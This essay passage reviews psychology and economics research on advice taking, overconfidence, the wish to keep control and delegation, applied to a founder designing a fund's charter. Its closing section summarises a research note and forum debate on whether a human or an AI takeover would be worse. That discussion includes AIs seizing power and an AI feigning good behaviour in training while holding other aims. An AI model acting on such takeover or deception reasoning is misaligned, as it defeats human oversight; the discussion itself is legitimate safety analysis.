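Models of delegation can show when the founder would gain by giving up a decision, but not whether she would notice. Psychologists and economists have studied how readily people take advice and let others decide, and how well they foresee changes in themselves, mostly with students, small sums of money and decisions that take a few minutes. Nobody has run an experiment on values that must last for centuries. We can learn from this research what habits a founder is likely to bring to her charter, but very little about how the charter would work out.

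### How far people move towards advice

Suppose a student has to say when the Suez Canal opened. She guesses 1905 and then learns that another student guessed 1830. Psychologists measure how much she listens with a simple ratio:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

The weight is 0 if she keeps her own answer, 1 if she switches to the other student's, and 0.5 if she splits the difference, which puts her answer between 1867 and 1868. The canal opened in 1869.

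Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, measured this weight in three studies and found that people discount advice relative to their own opinion. They also found that people form opinions of advisers quickly, and that advisers may lose a good reputation more easily than they gain one. Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, asked 30 students fifteen questions about historical dates and paid a bonus for accurate final answers. The advice came from other students, who were about as accurate as the participants. The participants gave it an average weight of only 0.27, which would move the guess about Suez from 1905 to 1885. All but two of the 30 gave the advice less than half the weight on average.

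Their stubbornness made their estimates only slightly less accurate. The average error fell from 56 years before the advice to 45 years afterwards. Using the true dates, Yaniv calculated that the best weight to give the advice was about 0.44, but using that weight would have reduced errors by only another 3% to 6%. Most of the benefit came from hearing a second opinion at all. A founder who consults widely but yields reluctantly may therefore do nearly as well as one who yields readily, at least on questions like these.

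In a second study, with 48 people, Yaniv varied how far the advice was from the participant's own answer. Those who knew more history gave a weight of 0.33 to advice close to their own answer and 0.17 to advice far from it. Those who knew less gave distant advice nearly half the weight. It's often sensible to doubt an answer a century away from one's own, but this habit would lead the founder to listen least to the trustee who thinks animal pain counts for nothing, and even less if she felt more expert.

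But compromise isn't valuable in itself. In a third study, with 76 people, a computer made up the advice by adding or subtracting a fixed number of years, so half of it pointed away from the truth. The average error hardly changed, falling from 65.6 to 63.4 years. People gain from advice when it contains information they lack, and nobody can assume that the moral opinions of trustees who haven't been born will contain such information.

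Later work has confirmed the general pattern. Across 129 data sets with 17,296 participants, people moved 39% of the way towards advice on average, 48% when they thought the advice was good and 32% when they thought it was poor. Some evidence suggests that studies finding less movement went unpublished, so the true average may be lower. When people knew nothing useful about the adviser, they moved 35% of the way on questions with a definite answer, but 55% on uncertain forecasts and matters of opinion, such as how to rate a service. The higher figure is only weak evidence that people listen more about ethics, because rating a service is very different from giving up a conviction.

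An average can also hide different kinds of behaviour. In *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, Helmer, Ventura and colleagues analysed more than 100,000 answers from 49 studies, and separated people who ignored the advice from those who adopted it completely and those who compromised. Compromise was the most common response overall, but ignoring the advice was more common in some studies. Few people adopted it completely. The founder's trustees could therefore include some who never take advice, even if the average trustee takes a little.

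Yaniv's explanation is that people know their own reasons but can't see anyone else's. *Decision-making for a social world* describes an experiment that supports this. Participants who had no opinion of their own when they saw other people's estimates weighed them without favouritism, and their final answers were more accurate than those of participants who already had a view. The founder can't forget what she thinks about pigs, but on matters she hasn't considered, such as how long a trustee should serve, she could ask several people before writing anything down.

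These studies treat equal weighting as the ideal because the adviser is honest and about as well informed as the person he advises. The thesis *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* argues that people bring to the laboratory a caution that serves them well outside it, where trusting too easily can end very badly. This is a fair defence of discounting a salesman's advice, but a weaker one when the advice comes from a friend with nothing to sell.

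### Power and confidence

Most of these participants were guessing dates, so their situation differs from that of the founder, who has a fortune. *The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy* (See, Morrison and colleagues, 2011) reports four studies of whether power makes people listen less.

See and colleagues first asked 208 people about to start a business degree to rate their own power and confidence at work. Coworkers then rated how far each person took advice. People who reported more power were rated as taking slightly less advice. The simple correlation was only −0.09, and the link was statistically significant only after the researchers allowed for sex, how long the coworkers had worked with the person and whether they thought the person a good leader. The link was stronger among 63 undergraduates who estimated tuition fees at seven universities, with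 a correlation of −0.33 between their sense of power and the weight they gave to advice.

Both results may arise because confident people are more likely to gain power, rather than because power makes people take less advice. So in the next study, See and colleagues asked 254 adults to guess the value of the coins in three jars. Some participants then wrote for a couple of minutes about a time when they had power over others, some about a time when they lacked it, and some about their recent meals. The advice they received was the right answer, rounded to the nearest dollar, but they weren't told this. The weights these groups gave the advice were 0.19, 0.28 and 0.26 respectively.

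In the last study, 126 students wrote similar essays and received real advice of mixed quality. Those who had written about having power gave the advice a weight of 0.19, against 0.25 for those who had written about lacking it. The powerful group were also more confident, although their first answers were no more accurate. Their final estimates of tuition fees were off by $10,015 on average, compared with $8,748 for the other group. See and colleagues describe the powerful group as less accurate, but the difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard (*p* = 0.086). There is firmer evidence that the powerful group lost more accuracy by not always averaging their answers with the adviser's. Doing so would have reduced their average error by $1,542, compared with $498 for the other group.

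I put limited weight on the two experiments with essays because they use a technique psychologists call priming, which has a poor record. Of 52 attempts by independent teams to repeat social priming experiments, none produced a significant effect in the original direction, whereas 12 of 18 did when an original researcher took part. A separate set of experiments with 603 people found that a sense of power had little or no effect on motor skill, although an earlier study had reported that it improved people's golf. The finding on advice could still be right, because writing about one's own life is a stronger cue than many of those that failed.

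*Some People Heed Advice Less than Others* (Schultze, Gerlach and Rittich, 2018) reports three studies with 793 people. It found that those with more agency, a lasting trait that includes assertiveness and ambition, took less advice because they thought themselves more competent. People who make large fortunes probably have more of this trait than most, so the founder might reasonably suspect that she listens too little, even if briefly feeling rich has no effect on how people take advice.

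### Better than the average person

Besides trusting her own answers, the founder may keep control because she thinks she is more decent than the people who would replace her. Most people think they are more decent than others. *The Better-Than-Average Effect in Comparative Self-Evaluation* (Zell, Strickhouser and colleagues, 2019) combined 291 samples with more than 950,000 participants. People rated themselves about 0.78 standard deviations above their average peer. The effect was larger for personality traits than for abilities, and larger among European Americans than among East Asians.

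Thinking oneself better than average can be reasonable. If a few people are very dishonest, they lower the average, and most of the others are above it. People also know more about themselves than about strangers, so they may cautiously rate the average person near the middle of the scale. Tappin and McKay (2016), in *The Illusion of Moral Superiority*, tried to separate this reasonable caution from self-flattery.

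Participants rated themselves and the average person from 1 to 7 on thirty traits, and the main analysis used the answers of 270 people. The researchers then measured how closely each person's self-ratings resembled the group's. If people are very alike on some dimension, a person who rates herself highly should rate others highly too. By this method, a fully reasonable person would rate the average person's moral traits at 0.85 times her rating of herself, plus 0.61. Reversing this formula gives the self-rating that her opinion of others would justify. For example, participants rated the average person's trustworthiness at 4.30, which justifies a self-rating of (4.30 − 0.61) ÷ 0.85, or 4.34, but they rated their own at 6.10.

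| Trait | Rating of the average person | Self-rating this would justify | Actual self-rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy | 4.30 | 4.34 | 6.10 |
| Honest | 4.44 | 4.51 | 5.93 |
| Hard-working | 4.44 | 4.66 | 5.71 |
| Warm | 4.48 | 5.21 | 5.13 |

The table shows the pattern but simplifies Tappin and McKay's analysis, which also accounts for how desirable people think each trait is. People differ a good deal in sociability, so someone who thinks she is warmer than average may well be right. But they describe their own honesty similarly, so they have little reason to think everyone else is less honest. Tappin and McKay concluded that nearly everyone irrationally inflated their moral qualities, and did so more than for other traits. They also mention earlier research in which violent criminals considered themselves more moral than law-abiding people.

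These ratings concern traits like honesty, and an honest person can still be wrong about pigs. We also can't tell from a general bias which individuals are mistaken. Zell and colleagues point out that everybody could overrate themselves and still be nearly right about who ranks above whom. So the founder may be more trustworthy than her trustees, but she can't infer this from feeling sure, because she would probably feel sure even if it were false.

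Her trustees would feel equally sure of themselves. Learning that she overrates her own judgement gives her a reason to be less confident, but not yet a reason to think that theirs is better. Suppose she believes she is right about moral questions 90% of the time and is actually right 70% of the time. She should still make a decision herself rather than leave it to someone who is right 60% of the time. Feeling superior may not change how people behave, either. According to *Self-enhancement in moral hypocrisy*, some researchers found no link between moral superiority and behaviour in trust games, while others found that people behaved better after being made to feel superior.

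### Expecting to stay the same

People may also overestimate how permanent their present values are. In *The End of History Illusion* (2013), the psychologists Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson studied more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. They asked some participants how much their personality, values and preferences had changed in the past ten years, and others how much these would change in the next ten. At every age, people remembered more change than people ten years younger expected. In another of their studies, people would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band play in ten years' time, but $80 to see the band that was their favourite ten years ago play now.

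The comparison sets some people's memories against other people's forecasts, so the gap could arise because people exaggerate how much they have changed. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson partly addressed this with data from a survey that had measured the same adults' personalities about ten years apart, and found that forecasts of change were too low. They had no such check for values.

A sensible forecast can also look like an illusion. Suppose a woman rates the importance of tradition to her at 5 out of 10 and knows that in ten years her rating is equally likely to be 3 or 7. Her best single guess is still 5, so a researcher who compares that guess with her current rating will record that she expects no change. In fact, she expects to change but can't predict the direction, and ten years later she will correctly report a change of 2.

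The founder should be careful with her own forecasts for the same reason. If she imagines holding the same convictions at seventy, that may only mean she can't guess which ones she will lose. The finding makes it riskier to choose the fixed draft on the assumption that she would never want to amend it, though it gives her no reason to think her later values will be better.

### Paying to avoid depending on someone

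Someone might judge other people fairly and still dislike depending on them. In *Trust, Risk and Betrayal* (2004), the economists Iris Bohnet and Richard Zeckhauser offered people a choice between a safe outcome, which gave them and a partner 10 points each, and a risky one. If the risk went well, both would get 15 points. If it went badly, they would get 8 and the partner 22. Anyone who only wanted the most points for themselves on average should have taken the risk if the chance of a good result was above 2 in 7, or 29%.

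On average, people wanted at least a 32% chance of a good result when a random device decided it, and at least 54% when their partner did. Bohnet and Zeckhauser called the difference betrayal aversion, since the possible payments were identical and only the cause of a loss had changed. However, Detlef Fetchenhauer and David Dunning reported in 2012 that people facing poor odds were more willing to bet on a stranger's honesty than on a lottery with the same odds, perhaps because it feels rude to treat someone as a cheat.

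Betrayal aversion makes some sense when the loss is one's own, because being cheated hurts more than being unlucky. It's a poor guide for the founder, because a hen that goes without help suffers just as much whether a trustee was dishonest or the stock market fell.

People also pay to keep control when nobody could betray them. In *The Control Premium* (2014), David Owens, Zachary Grossman and Ryan Fackler let participants choose whether to bet on themselves or on a partner to answer a quiz question correctly. To maximize their expected earnings given their stated beliefs, participants should have bet on themselves 56.4% of the time. They did so 64.9% of the time, and the average participant gave up between 8% and 15% of expected earnings from these bets to stay in control. Overconfidence can't fully explain this, because the 56.4% figure is already based on what participants believed about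 their own ability.

Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Holger Herz measured the same preference differently in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (2014). They first found the point at which a person in charge was indifferent between deciding and letting somebody else decide. Each option amounted to a gamble with known odds, so they later asked the same people to price both gambles with no decision attached. On average, people valued the gamble that came with giving up control 16.7% more, so they had been acting as if the right to decide made up the difference.

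Fehr, Herz and Tom Wilkening had already reported a related result in *The Lure of Authority* (2013). A principal and an agent could each work to find out which project was best, and the principal could let the agent choose. Many principals kept the choice even when they would have earned more by handing it over. They then worked harder than was profitable, while their agents worked too little.

Many people enjoy running their own affairs, and it isn't irrational to pay for something one enjoys. But if the founder gives up a tenth of what the fund could achieve because she likes to decide, she is spending money on herself that was meant for strangers and animals.

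Controlling people can also make them give less, but the evidence that this outweighs the benefits of control hasn't held up well. In *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006), Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld gave agents 120 points and let them pass any number to a principal, who received double. The principal could leave the agent free or insist on a minimum. Agents left free passed on 23 points on average, while those who had to give at least 10 passed on 17.5. Many took the rule as a sign of distrust. Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner repeated the experiment four times with 476 people, and reported in 2012 that agents' negative reactions to control were usually too weak to make it a mistake.

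So if the founder requires trustees to spend at least a tenth of the income on animals, those who would have spent a fifth might resent the rule and spend only a tenth. But those who would have spent nothing would have to spend a tenth too, and on the later evidence that gain is probably larger than the loss.

### When rulers die in office

*Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), by Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken, uses historical data to study what happens when one person decides for a whole country, which experiments with points can't show. Countries often replace their leaders because of how the economy is doing, which makes it hard to tell what the leader contributed. Jones and Olken therefore looked at 57 national leaders who died in office from illness or accident after the Second World War, because the timing of such deaths has little to do with the economy.

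Growth changed after the deaths of autocrats by more than chance would explain, but the deaths of democratic leaders made no clear difference. Jones and Olken estimated that a leader better by one standard deviation raises annual growth by about 1.5 percentage points.

This is good evidence that a single person's judgement matters more when nobody can overrule it. But growth rose after some deaths and fell after others, so it doesn't show that autocrats do worse on average. China grew much faster after Mao Zedong died in 1976, but a country that loses a capable autocrat may get a bad one. Growth is also a narrow measure. Even a long dictatorship ends when the dictator dies, but a ruler who could lock in his values would remove that limit, so it would matter a great deal what kind of person was likely to become such a ruler.

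### The kind of person who takes everything

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, asks whether a person or an AI would do more harm by taking over the world in a rough research note, *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025). His main point is that people don't acquire total power at random, and that someone willing to seize it is more likely than the average person to be narcissistic, manipulative and callous. So even someone who thinks well of most people should expect a usurper to be worse than most.

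The same reasoning applies to AI, and at first seems to make AI look worse. Davidson thinks that the AI systems of early 2025 behaved better than people typically do, because their makers rewarded them for being kind and honest, while evolution often rewarded selfishness. But we know much less about what future AIs will value, so our guesses about them should be more spread out. He illustrates this with two bell curves and a cut-off. Suppose that people's values average 0 on a scale of goodness with a standard deviation of 1, that AIs' values average 1 with a standard deviation of 3, and that any person or AI below −2 would seize power. AIs are then better on average, but those that seize power average about −3.6, compared with about −2.4 for people, because the wider curve reaches further down.

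Davidson then qualifies this, saying that whether someone seizes power depends less on how good their long-term aims are than on whether they respect the law and other people's freedom. An AI might have been trained badly in accepting human control but well in everything else. A takeover would then be strong evidence that the AI was uncooperative, but only moderate evidence that its aims were bad.

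We can change the example to match. Suppose usurpers of both kinds are two standard deviations below average in respect for others' rights. If that trait correlates at 0.7 with good values among people, human usurpers average −1.4 on good values. If the correlation among AIs is only 0.2, AI usurpers do better, averaging −0.2. The two are equal if the correlation among AIs is 0.4, and the AIs are worse if it is higher. Nobody has measured either correlation, so the argument can't show by itself which kind of usurper has better values.

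Davidson also has other reasons for leaning towards the view that a human takeover would be worse. People can be sadistic or vengeful, while an AI with strange aims would have no such motive. A human ruler might also make enormous mistakes that a very intelligent AI would avoid, though taking the AI's advice could prevent some of them. On the other hand, a tyrant who is secure and extremely rich has less reason to mistreat anyone. Future AIs may also get most of their training from automatically marked tasks, which could teach them to care more about tidy code and steady progress than about kindness. An AI with those drives might fill the future with things worth little to us.

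Readers on the forum LessWrong, where the note appeared as *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, disagreed about the spread of outcomes. One thought it was about as wide for people as for AIs, because many ordinary people have horrifying values. Several others said the comparison depends entirely on how hard it is to give an AI good aims. If it is easy, Davidson may be right, but if it is hard, an AI clever enough to take over would behave well in training whatever it wanted, so its good behaviour would be no evidence about its aims. This objection is serious because Davidson's high average for AIs rests largely on how they behave while people are watching.

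Another reader argued that an AI is much more likely to kill everyone than a person is, since nearly everything people want, even from their victims, requires other people to exist. Someone replied that a dictator might find AIs more amusing, more obedient and better company, and replace his subjects with them. Someone else suggested that a tyrant's cruelty would stay local, because few power-hungry people care what happens in other galaxies. That is some comfort, but many people have ugly views about how everyone ought to live, and a ruler with enough technology could enforce his at any distance.

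The selection argument is stronger than the comparison with AI. It requires only that people willing to take everything tend to be worse than average, not that most people are bad. It applies to the founder's fund in a mild form. If the open draft gives one trustee sole control of the money, people who want to command a fortune will be especially keen to apply. The job would appeal to them less if a second body could stop them.
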